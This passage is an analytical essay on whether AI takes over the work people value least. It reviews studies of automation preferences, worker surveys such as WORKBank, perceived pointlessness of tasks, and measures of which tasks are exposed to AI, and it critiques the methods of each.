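The physician Hans Rosling argued that the washing machine was one of humanity's greatest innovations because it saved caregivers, most of them women, a huge amount of time and effort (Coyle 2024, *Why Digital Technologies Make Life More Complicated*). A wash cycle is a fixed procedure, so the machine fits Autor and colleagues' account, and few people miss scrubbing and wringing by hand. People still had to sort and fold the laundry, which takes eyes and hands that can deal with any garment.

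Hours of housework did not fall in proportion to the time washing machines saved on each load, partly because families washed clothes more often and came to expect cleaner ones. This doesn't count against the claim that machines take over the tasks people value least, because people can want more clean laundry and less scrubbing, and a washing machine gives them both.

Other activities are harder to separate from their results. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, in *Man Versus Machine*, ran six studies of people who see an activity as part of who they are. They argue that such people want to credit the result to their own skill, which they can't do when a machine supplies the skill. A keen baker should therefore refuse a bread machine but accept a dough kneader, since kneading is repetitive and doesn't distinguish good bakers from bad ones.

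They tested this example with 403 people online, asking how willing they would be to borrow one of the machines. Strong identification with baking cut the average score for the bread machine from 1.52 to 0.12. For the kneader it made little difference, with scores of 1.25 and 1.08. In three other experiments, people chose whether to take a product with an automated feature:

| Activity | Group with a stronger identity or identity motive | Share choosing automation | Comparison group |
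|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Students whose identity as cyclists the researchers had made salient | 66% | 78% |
| Fishing | People who identified strongly with fishing | 45% | 61% |
| Cycling | People with an identity-related reason to ride | 57% | 80% |

The anglers refused the automatic rod even though they believed it would help them bring home more fish, according to Rotterdam School of Management, where the researchers worked. The cycling result in the last row shows that the value of a task can depend on the occasion. Someone who would never put a motor on her weekend bike may be happy to have one on her commute, though her legs do the same work on both trips. A ranking of tasks by average enjoyment cannot show this difference.

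The resistance in these experiments was also modest. More than half the people with an identity-related reason to ride still took the automated feature, as did 45% of the committed anglers. Most of the choices had small or hypothetical stakes and were made by online participants or students. The exception was a study of 150 car owners. Those who had earlier said that driving was a big part of their lives were more likely to own a manual car, even after the researchers controlled for their skill and how well they expected each type of gearbox to perform.

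Buyers can also choose only among the products on sale. Leung and colleagues mention Spyker, a small Dutch sports car maker that for years offered no automatic gearbox because it thought one would spoil skillful driving. It began offering one because the lack of an automatic was hurting sales in China. This gave drivers more options, but a manufacturer guided by sales could just as easily drop the manual version.

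### Generative AI at home

People could choose whether to use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, at home. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They classified websites as mainly for leisure or for productive purposes such as education, job searches and research, and looked at what people were doing in the half hour around each visit to ChatGPT. People mostly used ChatGPT alongside the productive sites.

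Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from those that don't, for example because somebody has started a course. Blank and colleagues therefore measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites whose functions a chatbot could later perform. They used this measure to predict adoption, and compared households by their predicted adoption. Adopting ChatGPT did not change the time people spent on productive browsing, which includes time on ChatGPT itself, but it raised the leisure share of their browsing by about 30 percentage points. Total leisure browsing rose by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times what it would have been.

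There is reason to doubt an effect that large. The method works only if, after controlling for income, age, region and the broad mix of sites visited, households' browsing in 2021 affected their later leisure only through ChatGPT. Many children and students were still learning partly from home in 2021, so households that spent time on educational sites that year might have shifted toward leisure later even without a chatbot, although the controls should remove some of this. The estimate that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient is even less direct. Blank and colleagues could not observe what people produced, so they inferred the gain from a model of how people divide their time.

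If the broad result is right, it fits the promise fairly well, because people used AI for errands and spent the time they saved on leisure. Blank told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, that AI helps people do "tedious home tasks" more efficiently, but that they don't seem to spend the extra time learning new skills. However, Blank and colleagues sorted websites by purpose and did not ask whether people enjoyed using them, so "tedious" is a judgment about the sites. Someone might enjoy researching a holiday more than watching a video afterwards.

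The records also cover only home computer use, so they exclude phone use, cooking and cleaning. These households got help with reading and research, but not with the dishes mentioned in Joanna Maciejewska's complaint.

### Why the record may not carry over

Earlier machines took over uncomfortable and dangerous work first. They took over monotonous work less consistently, and they did not reliably spare meaningful work, since men in factories and assistants in pharmacies could lose work they cared about. Where machines did take over work people disliked, employers had not needed to consult anyone's feelings, because engineers can write rules only for a task that goes much the same way each time, and that sameness also bores people.

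Developers train generative AI on examples instead of writing rules for it, and it picks up patterns that the people who made those examples could not have spelled out. Autor and colleagues allowed for something like this in 2003, when they wrote that tasks demanding creativity and flexibility "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". Systems trained on examples can now read handwriting and drive through city traffic, both of which they had cited as work that could not be reduced to rules.

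Automating a task now requires a large supply of examples, and dull tasks are no more likely than others to have one. People have published vast amounts of prose, pictures and code, some of it for the pleasure of making it, but hardly anyone has recorded how their hands move when they fold a fitted sheet. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) draws the same contrast between earlier automation, which mainly took over routine tasks, and generative AI, which takes part in writing and coming up with ideas.

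There are still reasons to expect some overlap between what AI does well and what people would gladly give up. Routine documents are also common in the training data, and a form letter is easier to get right than a novel. Rule-based technology itself made this overlap likely, but with AI it has to be measured task by task. Personal choice may protect some valued work at home, where a keen baker can buy a kneading machine without buying a bread machine. An illustrator can't stop clients from switching to generated images.

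## Which tasks workers say they want AI to take

The promise that AI will free people for better work assumes that they want to hand over the tasks they value least. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025), a Stanford University study, tested this assumption by having 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rate 844 of their own tasks between January and May 2025. In addition, 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do the same tasks. The resulting database is called WORKBank.

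### The survey and its main results

Shao and colleagues used a language model to pick out the tasks on O\*NET's list that someone could finish on a computer. The survey therefore covers filing and financial analysis, but not cleaning, cooking or lifting patients. Workers first talked through their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. They said how much they would worry about being replaced if AI could do each task, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving salary aside. The next question began, "If an AI system can do this task for you completely ..." Answers ran from 1, "not at all", to 5, "entirely". Shao and colleagues call this rating automation desire.

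The average rating was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1% of tasks. Strong feelings were rare: only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. These are some of the tasks at the two ends:

| Occupation | Task | Average desire (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks | Adjust pay to correct earlier errors | 4.60 |
| Statisticians | Report the results of statistical analyses | 4.50 |
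| Logistics analysts | Use analytic methods to predict or control operations | 4.33 |
| Graphic designers | Create designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Librarians | Catalog books and other materials | 1.67 |
| Editors | Write stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Travel clerks | Trace lost baggage | 1.50 |

Many of these preferences fit the promise that AI will take over routine work and leave people the skilled work. Workers would give up scheduling and record-keeping, while editors want to keep writing and designers want to keep designing. But logistics analysts would also hand over analysis, the skilled part of their job, and librarians want to keep cataloging, which closely follows written rules.

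Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and only 17.1% of their tasks had an average rating above 3. One wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious but added, "No content creation." Joanna Maciejewska made nearly the same complaint about art and laundry.

When workers rated a task 3 or higher, the survey asked them why and let them tick several reasons from a list. They ticked the statement about higher-value work in 69.4% of these cases, the figure Stanford HAI reported, and stress in 25.5%. The 69.4% is weaker support for the promise than it sounds, because it is a share of favorable answers, not of workers, and leaves out people who didn't want a task automated. The statement's ready-made wording also doesn't specify whose value it means. A payroll clerk who ticked it may have been thinking of work she finds more interesting, or of work her manager cares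 about more.

Shao and colleagues found concerns or negative feelings in 28% of workers' spoken answers about how they might use AI. Of that group, 23% feared losing their jobs, the figure Stanford HAI cites, which is about 6% of all the workers. A further 45% of the group doubted that AI was accurate or reliable. The true share who were worried was probably higher, because that part of the survey didn't ask workers directly about their fears.

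### How much enjoyment explains

Shao and colleagues used rank correlations to see what was associated with workers' desire for automation. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for.

| Compared with automation desire | Correlation | Share of variation |
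|---|---|---|
| How much workers enjoy the task | −0.28 | 8% |
| How much they worry about losing their job | −0.22 | 5% |
| How well experts think AI can do the task | 0.17 | 3% |

Workers tend to want AI to take the tasks they enjoy less, but the tendency is weak. Enjoyment rankings leave over 90% of the variation in desire for automation unexplained. The shares explained by enjoyment and by worry about losing tasks can't simply be added together, because people may worry most about losing the tasks they enjoy.

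Part of the reason is that people who do the same task disagree about whether they want AI to take it. Shao and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, only about 5% of the variation in desire is between tasks, and the rest is between individual ratings of the same task. On average, at most about eight people rated each task. If the 5% figure is right, the standard formula for averaging ratings implies that only about 30% of the variation in eight-person averages reflects the tasks themselves, and the rest depends on who happened to answer.

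This makes the extreme scores in the first table less reliable than they look, since a handful of keen tax preparers could produce a perfect 5.00. The correlation with the experts' ratings is also probably too low, because random noise in one ranking makes it match another less well. Shao and colleagues repeated their analysis on 238 tasks for which raters agreed more and the average rating was further from the middle, and found that 40% of the variation lay between tasks. However, selecting tasks on which people agree is bound to raise that figure, so it is weak evidence about the other 606.

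People also disagreed about what to hand over to AI before today's chatbots. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, had people on an online work platform consider 100 tasks from work and daily life. For each task, five people said how much control they would give AI if they were doing it themselves. Their agreement score was 0.063, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cleaning the house was one of the most divisive tasks. No task's average score favored full automation.

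There may be no single list of low-value tasks for AI to take, even within one occupation. Letting each worker choose which tasks to give to AI would avoid taking work from people who want to keep it, but it would be harder to manage and would save less if the software is only worthwhile when everyone uses it.

### Four zones of tasks

Shao and colleagues combined workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what AI could do, and sorted the tasks into four zones:

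| Zone | Do workers want AI to do it? | Can AI do it, according to experts? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "green light" | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Automation "red light" | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

Workers wanted AI to take 58% of the tasks that experts thought it could do, and 50% of those that experts thought it couldn't. This small difference also shows how weak the correlation between desire and capability is.

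The borders of the zones are also less clear than the table suggests. The two zones with high desire hold 55.8% of the tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks averaged above 3. These zones probably include tasks that averaged exactly 3, which would put about a tenth of all tasks at the border.

The best-known finding from WORKBank is a mismatch between what workers want and where investment goes. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies funded by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, to the tasks their products were meant for. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers don't want AI. Stanford HAI summarized this as 41% of tasks, rather than matches, and concluded that much AI implementation is unwanted or not technically possible.

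But those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so spreading start-ups evenly over all the tasks would have produced slightly more unwanted matches than Shao and colleagues found. The average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between zones either. This suggests that investors give little weight to workers' wishes, not that they favor unwanted automation. The economics of wages would predict this, because a clerk's dislike of a task adds little to what her employer will pay for software.

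The other mismatch concerns what people use AI for. Shao and colleagues compared workers' desire for automation with records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations with the highest average desire accounted for only 1.26% of use, which the researchers take as a sign of unmet demand for automation. But the figure means little without knowing how many people work in those occupations. If the ten occupations employ about 1.26% of the workers in the comparison, their workers use Claude as much as everyone else does. This is a real possibility, because WORKBank covers some very small occupations, such as geographers.

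WORKBank's capability ratings have aged more than the rest of its data. The experts rated what AI could do in early 2025, and even then they agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer check, with 130 tests built around duties that WORKBank's workers wanted to hand over. The tests cover 35 occupations with high average desire for automation and large total wages. In each test, an AI agent had to work through a folder of reference files, some of which conflicted with each other, and produce what a professional would. The agent earned credit for a conclusion only if it also got every step leading to it right.

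On the harder half of the tests, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in the month the Stanford survey ended, scored 21.9% with the same software around it. AI's score on work people want to give away therefore roughly doubled in a year, and developers have released stronger models since. If experts repeated the ratings today, they would probably move many tasks from the R&D opportunity zone into the green-light zone, and others from low priority into the red-light zone. As of May 2026, Stanford's SALT Lab had not announced a second round of the survey on its project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

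### Tasks that feel pointless

Enjoyment is only one part of a task's value to the person doing it. Checking a drug dose is dull, but a pharmacist may be proud of never getting one wrong. Ghia and colleagues measured meaning instead, by asking 202 US workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The workers rated how far they agreed with five statements about each task:

- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
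- It doesn't contribute to their organization's goals.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.
- They do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or for appearances.

The answers tended to rise and fall together, so Ghia and colleagues combined them into one score of perceived pointlessness. They also asked almost the same question about automation as the Stanford survey. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average), workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. Workers also thought the more pointless tasks would need less human involvement when AI did them. A separate study by Ranjit and colleagues, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), examined how workers rate the meaning of tasks that are exposed to AI.

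This is better evidence for the claim about what workers want than the Stanford correlations, though the effect is moderate. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above adds less than one step on the scale. The estimate adjusts for task and occupation, so it relies largely on comparing people who do the same task. It shows that a worker who finds a task pointless is keener for AI to take it than a colleague who doesn't. It is weaker evidence that some tasks are pointless to everybody and could be automated first.

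The five statements come from the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book that a large share of modern jobs are "bullshit jobs". He meant jobs so useless or harmful that even the people who hold them can't justify them, although they have to pretend otherwise. Graeber thought these jobs were multiplying because the economy had come to resemble feudalism, with companies taking a share of wealth instead of producing it, and powerful people in them spending some of it on retinues of underlings. He expected to find these jobs mainly in finance, law, administration and marketing, and he expected young graduates with student debts to be particularly likely to take them.

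Graeber put the share of useless work between 37% and 60%. The lower figure came from a poll in which 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) tested his ideas with the European Working Conditions Survey. In 2015, only 4.8% of almost 30,000 employees in the EU said they rarely or never had the feeling of doing useful work. This was down from 7.2% in 2005, whereas Graeber said the share was rising quickly.

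The pattern across occupations also contradicted Graeber, who had used refuse collectors and cleaners as examples of people whose work is plainly useful. The share of workers who felt their work was useless was 15.2% among laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport, 9.7% among refuse workers and similar groups, and 8.1% among cleaners and helpers, but 1.9% among business and administration professionals. Young British graduates were half as likely as other young British workers to feel this way.

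Some of the gap between 37% and 4.8% comes from the questions. Soffia and colleagues point out that making a meaningful contribution to the world is a demanding standard. Feeling useful is easier, since someone can be useful to a boss whose own work achieves nothing. The researchers also counted people who felt useful only "sometimes" as having useful jobs. But they cite a study of 37 countries in which just 8% of workers disagreed that their job was useful to society, which is much closer to their own 4.8% than to Graeber's 37%.

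These figures are for whole jobs, so useful jobs could still contain many pointless tasks. The greater difficulty with using Graeber's idea to choose tasks for AI is that work may feel useless for reasons unrelated to the task itself. Graeber believed that workers' own judgment was the best guide to whether their work had any value to society. Soffia and colleagues found that feeling useful was most closely linked to having a respectful boss and being able to apply your own ideas (both correlations were 0.32), followed by having enough time to do the job (0.29). They suggest that bad management can stop people from seeing the value of what they do.

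Soffia and colleagues interviewed each worker only once, so their data can't show whether disrespectful management or the feeling that work is pointless came first. Managers may also treat people worse when the work really is of little use. But if Soffia and colleagues are right that disrespect makes work feel pointless, giving the pointless tasks to AI wouldn't remove the cause, and workers might soon find their remaining tasks pointless too.

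Ghia and colleagues don't share Graeber's view that workers' judgment determines what a task is worth to others. Two of their examples of high-scoring tasks are processing loan applications, which borrowers need, and preparing legal documents, which clients need. Li and colleagues report that reporters in WORKBank most wanted AI to check reference materials for facts, a task that newspaper readers rely on someone doing well.

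For tasks they found pointless, workers also preferred an AI that was fast, simple and decisive over one that explained itself or was very precise. That is reasonable for someone who wants a chore done, but a client who could end up with an error in their contract would want more care. Workers' preferences are therefore a better guide to which tasks AI should take over than to how carefully it should do them.

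### What stated wishes can show

Doubts about AI's competence seem to affect people's answers, which suggests that not everyone takes the question about automation literally. Lubars and Tan found in 2019 that trust in AI was more closely related to people's preferences than motivation, difficulty or risk were. A 2026 survey that asked almost the same question as WORKBank had similar results.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, asking each about nine of 45 activities from work and private life. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of how much of an activity they wanted AI to do. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more desire for automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less.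 These figures adjust for people's general attitude to AI, but respondents who gave high ratings on every question could still have inflated the link with trust.

A low score can therefore mean that a worker loves a task or that she expects AI to do it badly. Better AI could remove the second objection but would make the first more urgent. Some tasks in the Stanford study's red-light zone may be there only because workers didn't yet trust the AI systems of early 2025. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for an activity wanted somewhat more automation of it. That fits this explanation, but it could also be that people who wanted help were the first to try AI.

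The same survey is the closest thing to a repeat of WORKBank in 2026, but it can't be used to tell whether wishes have changed, because it covered different activities and people. On a scale from 0 to 4, work tasks averaged 1.96, just below "a moderate amount". Travel scored highest, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. Respondents wanted AI to do the whole task in only 11.1% of the work cases.

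Workers also described in their own words how they would want AI to help. In around two-thirds of the usable answers, they asked for assistance or collaboration. In nearly half, they asked AI to carry out the task, and in a quarter they asked for both. One person wanted an AI to act on its own but get approval for major changes. A single score for automation desire can't distinguish that person from someone who wants to hand over the task entirely.

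The Stanford survey tried to capture this with a second question, about how much a person would need to work with the AI to do the task well. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues call the level workers chose the one they desire, but the question was about what the task would need, so the gap may partly reflect workers having a lower opinion of AI than the experts do.

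People can also say in a survey that they want a task automated without having to pay for it. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for an automated version of each activity. People wanted at least a little automation in 84% of cases, but the median offer was a one-time payment of $10, and in 29% of cases they would pay nothing. At work, employers usually pay for the software, so employees don't have to decide whether getting rid of a task is worth the price.

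Most of the respondents came from websites where people take surveys or do odd jobs for money. Of the 1,678 people Shao and colleagues first recruited, 1,060 came from Prolific, a survey platform, and 184 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Ghia and colleagues also used Prolific, and Wheeler and colleagues used it for part of their sample. People who earn money this way are used to working on computers and may be more open to AI than most workers. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge a bias in the other direction, since some workers may hide their wish for automation because they fear for their jobs. Epoch AI used a higher-quality sample in July 2026, when it surveyed 1,106 employed Americans from a panel that recruits members by sampling home addresses, but it asked what AI had already taken over, not what they wanted it to take.

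All these surveys also covered only the United States, where workers may be unusually wary. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an Amazon-funded survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, conducted in January 2024. Americans were the most pessimistic about what new technology would do to their jobs. Workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have stronger social safety nets, were the most positive about its effect on pay and job security. The survey didn't ask which tasks people would hand over, but its results suggest that a French accountant might give up a task more readily than an American one who dislikes it just as much. People who solved complex problems at work were also more positive, and this predicted attitudes better than having routine work did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people with the dullest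 jobs are the keenest on automation.

The workers in these surveys did not have the power to act on their answers. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference studies mostly record what workers want AI to do, not what happens after an employer installs it and decides who is accountable for the results.

Armstrong and colleagues tested what might change workers' views of a new technology. They described an imaginary technology to everyone, then told one randomly chosen group that they could advise on how to use it, and another that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The bonus made workers more positive about the technology, but the chance to give advice had no significant effect. Workers' views of automation thus depend partly on who gets the gains, which the question about automation desire leaves out. A tax preparer who wants AI to take over her scheduling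 may be assuming that she will keep her job and pay.

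## Which tasks AI can do, and how workers rate them

Workers may want AI to take over the tasks they find pointless, but AI might be better at other tasks. To find out, researchers need to measure how exposed each task is to AI and how the people who do it feel about it. Exposure is harder to measure, and different methods give different results.

### How researchers score exposure

Most studies use scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. For each task on O\*NET's list, they asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Later studies mostly use the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4. The average score ranges from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computing and mathematics, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated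 before ChatGPT* (2026).

The half point for tasks that need extra software is a convention, and it strongly affects how many workers count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the US workers in occupations with an average score above 0.5. There are 5.5 million if tasks that need extra software get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit.

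Mouchel and colleagues also had seven AI models rate all 18,796 tasks again, using a description of a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and work in office software. Six of the seven models put more tasks in the top class than GPT-4 had, but they were much less likely to give credit for software that nobody has built yet. After the researchers adjusted the ratings to fit records of how people use Claude, the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

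Ratings of which tasks AI can do depend partly on which model does the rating. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the 2023 rules to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels.

Another approach uses patents, on the theory that inventors file them for things they expect to build and sell. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023) uses 24,758 AI patents filed in the US between 2015 and 2022. Software that compares the meaning of texts found the most similar patent for each O\*NET task, and the study counted the tasks with the closest 10% of matches as affected by AI. Some of the matches are odd. For example, the software matched machine-tool operators' task of changing the programs on their machines to a patent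 for recording changes to network equipment on a blockchain.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead estimate which tasks developers could train AI to do. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and learns from feedback on how well it did. An AI model scored each task on eight features that make this kind of training easier, including a clear way to check the result and the ability to simulate the work cheaply. The 43.9% of tasks that need a physical body scored 0.

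The three approaches can give opposite results for the same job. Proofreaders are among the 20 occupations that Septiandri and colleagues list as least affected by AI, but they have the second-highest score of the 894 occupations in the training index, just behind data entry keyers. The patents are probably less reliable here, because most predate ChatGPT. Musicians and chief executives score high on the 2023 measure but low on the training index, partly because it is hard to judge the quality of their work objectively.

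The training index gives some support to the promise that AI will take routine work first. Its top ten includes payroll clerks, order clerks and insurance claims clerks. Their work follows rules and produces results that are easy to check, much like the work that earlier machines took over.

### The pay and conditions of exposed work

Exposed work tends to be better paid. Mouchel and colleagues calculated the average exposure of the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of US workers:

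| Ratings | Lowest-paid fifth | Highest-paid fifth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.177 | 0.498 |
| Seven models, 2026 | 0.127 | 0.493 |
| Seven models, 2026, adjusted to fit Claude use | 0.086 | 0.418 |

In March 2026, Anthropic combined the 2023 scores with records of what people use Claude for at work to measure how exposed jobs are to AI. In the three months before ChatGPT's release, the quarter of workers with the most exposed jobs by this measure earned 47% more on average than the 30% whose jobs had no exposure.

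The training index shows a weaker pattern. Its average is 34.2 out of 100 for the lowest-paid tenth of jobs, 42.7 for the eighth-lowest tenth and 39.0 for the highest-paid tenth. The pay data come from public professional profiles, which manual workers are less likely to have, so the figure for the lowest-paid jobs is probably too high. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear link between pay and exposure after adjusting for seniority.

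If wages measure a worker's value to her employer, most of this evidence goes against the claim that AI starts with low-value work. But employers pay wages for whole jobs, so wages don't show whether the exposed tasks are the valuable ones. A well-paid analyst may be exposed mainly because AI can format her tables, and the pay figures would look the same if it could do her analysis instead. The figures do suggest that exposed tasks are often profitable to automate.

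Exposed jobs also tend to have better working conditions. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, scored 754 US occupations on 21 conditions from O\*NET's surveys, including hazards, outdoor work, repetition and lack of discretion. Within the same broad family, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on the 2023 exposure measure scored 0.35 standard deviations lower for bad conditions. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the difference shrank to about 0.1 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The link therefore exists mostly because language models do desk work.

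The results for dull work are more informative. Yu's dullness score combines repetition, which includes working at a machine's pace, with having little say over tasks and priorities. Workers in the more exposed occupations had more say, but their work was not clearly less repetitive. The jobs exposed to language models thus seem to be ones in which people have some freedom, whether or not the work is repetitive.

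Yu also found 286 occupations with worse working conditions than the median and AI exposure at or below the median on two measures. These occupations, which include construction laborers, nursing assistants and housekeeping cleaners, account for about 41 million jobs. Relieving people of the most unpleasant work will take robots, which neither measure covers.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed tasks

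*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, by Ranjit and colleagues, compares individual tasks, because comparing whole occupations wouldn't show which parts of a job AI might take. The researchers started with 10,131 O\*NET tasks, most of them done on a computer. They chose at most ten per occupation, favoring tasks that were frequent and exposed to AI, and recruited people who did this work. That left 171 tasks that at least three participants knew very well.

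The 202 workers are the same people whose views on pointless tasks Ghia and colleagues reported. They rated their tasks on 33 items, using a five-point scale. Five items were about whether the task was pointless, and five were about its importance and the freedom, feedback and sense of accomplishment it gave them. Six were about status, such as whether giving up the task would make them less visible. Five were about human abilities, such as empathy and original thinking, and the other 12 were about happiness, health, relationships and other parts of a good life.

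To cover the other tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answer the same questions as a worker in each occupation. They classified a task as likely to be exposed if it was in the top quarter of the patent index by Septiandri and colleagues. After also filtering for computer work, they compared 3,179 tasks that were likely to be exposed with 2,349 that were not, adjusting for differences between occupations and sectors.

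Seven of the 33 items showed a difference that was statistically reliable and at least 0.1 points in size:

| Item | Exposed minus unexposed, in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Makes the worker feel happy or positive | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gives freedom in how to do it | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Benefits from in-person interaction | −0.23 | −0.18 |
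| Needs awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Helps build relationships | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Exposed tasks include drafting the first layout of a design as an art director and tabulating the probability of fires or natural disasters as an actuary. Unexposed tasks include counseling students and mentoring new teachers.

These differences are small. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed task would score higher on happiness than a randomly chosen unexposed one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

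The results are also mixed for workers. People who most enjoy creating things have reason to worry, but for those who most enjoy dealing with other people, AI would mostly leave their favorite tasks alone. A teacher who prefers working with students to planning lessons might welcome this.

There was no clear difference on any of the five items about pointlessness, or on the one about whether the task felt meaningful or worthwhile. The results therefore suggest that exposed tasks are slightly more enjoyable, but not that they are more meaningful.

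### How well the comparison holds up

GPT-4o alone rated about 98% of the tasks, so there are no human ratings to check those answers against. Where workers also rated tasks, its ratings differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater raised the agreement score from 0.634 to 0.742, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the score still rose by nearly three-quarters as much when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's answers at random between tasks. GPT-4o picked up something about how workers see particular tasks, but the improvement overstates how much.

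Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of tasks, but errors caused by a stereotype would not. If GPT-4o's ratings reflect a stereotype that designing things is fun and keeping records is not, design tasks will get happier ratings in every occupation, whatever the people who do them think. The researchers acknowledge that its ratings were more uniform than people's, and in some sectors more optimistic.

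The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the workers' own ratings of the 171 tasks, and found the same pattern for six of the seven items. The exception was creativity, the item with the largest difference in the main analysis. They suggest that workers underestimated how much novelty their tasks involved, while GPT-4o made finer distinctions. This explanation is hard to accept, because the researchers chose these workers for knowing the tasks well. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o overestimated the creativity in tasks that sound creative.

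Even the agreement on the other six items is limited evidence, because the workers gave only 620 sets of ratings, fewer than four per task. The researchers also favored exposed tasks when choosing which ones to ask about, so the human ratings are a poor sample of unexposed work.

The patent index may cause a larger problem, because patents describe new designs and technical methods, often in the same words that O\*NET uses for the tasks of engineers, scientists and designers. These tasks may look exposed partly because of the shared vocabulary, and they also tend to involve new ideas and freedom. If so, exposure and enjoyment would be linked even if AI were no better at these tasks than at others.

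The difference in personal contact may exist simply because the comparison is partly between computer work and face-to-face work. The researchers' examples of unexposed tasks include oral surgery and giving people directions to court offices. Their filter for computer work evidently let some other work through, perhaps because they had added many health care and education occupations by hand.

The evidence that enjoyable tasks are more exposed to AI is weak. These data better support the more modest conclusion that exposed tasks are not the ones workers enjoy least, which still counts against the promise that AI will automate the tasks people value least. The human ratings are public, so other researchers could match them with a 2026 exposure measure. The training index would be a good test because it ranks clerical work highest.

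### Two headlines from the same workers

Two findings from the same survey of 202 people seem to conflict. Ghia and colleagues report that workers want AI to take over the tasks they find pointless, while Ranjit and colleagues report that AI is reaching the tasks workers enjoy.

The headlines are about different questions. Ghia and colleagues asked workers what they wanted. Ranjit and colleagues used patents to assess what AI could do, and did not include workers' wishes in the comparison. Suppose an art director enjoys designing layouts and thinks her weekly status report is pointless. She wants AI to write the report, and AI can do both tasks. Her case fits both headlines, but we can't predict from either one which task her employer will automate.

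Ghia and colleagues mainly compared workers who do the same task, while Ranjit and colleagues compared different tasks with each other. Also, a task that isn't pointless, such as dismissing an employee, may still be unpleasant.

The studies' one real disagreement is over whether AI is better able to do the tasks people find more pointless. The workers expected AI to need less human involvement in such tasks, by 0.22 points on a five-level scale for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness. But in the patent-based comparison, exposed tasks were about as pointless as unexposed ones.

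Neither result comes from testing AI on the tasks. Workers may underestimate how much skill their dull tasks take, or assume that AI can do whatever they would like it to do. The patent index has the faults already described. JobBench does test AI on realistic work, but it covers only duties that workers wanted to hand over, so it can't show whether AI is better at those than at others. To find out whether AI is better at pointless work, researchers would have to test it on both pointless and worthwhile tasks and grade the results in the same way.

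### When nearly every computer task is exposed

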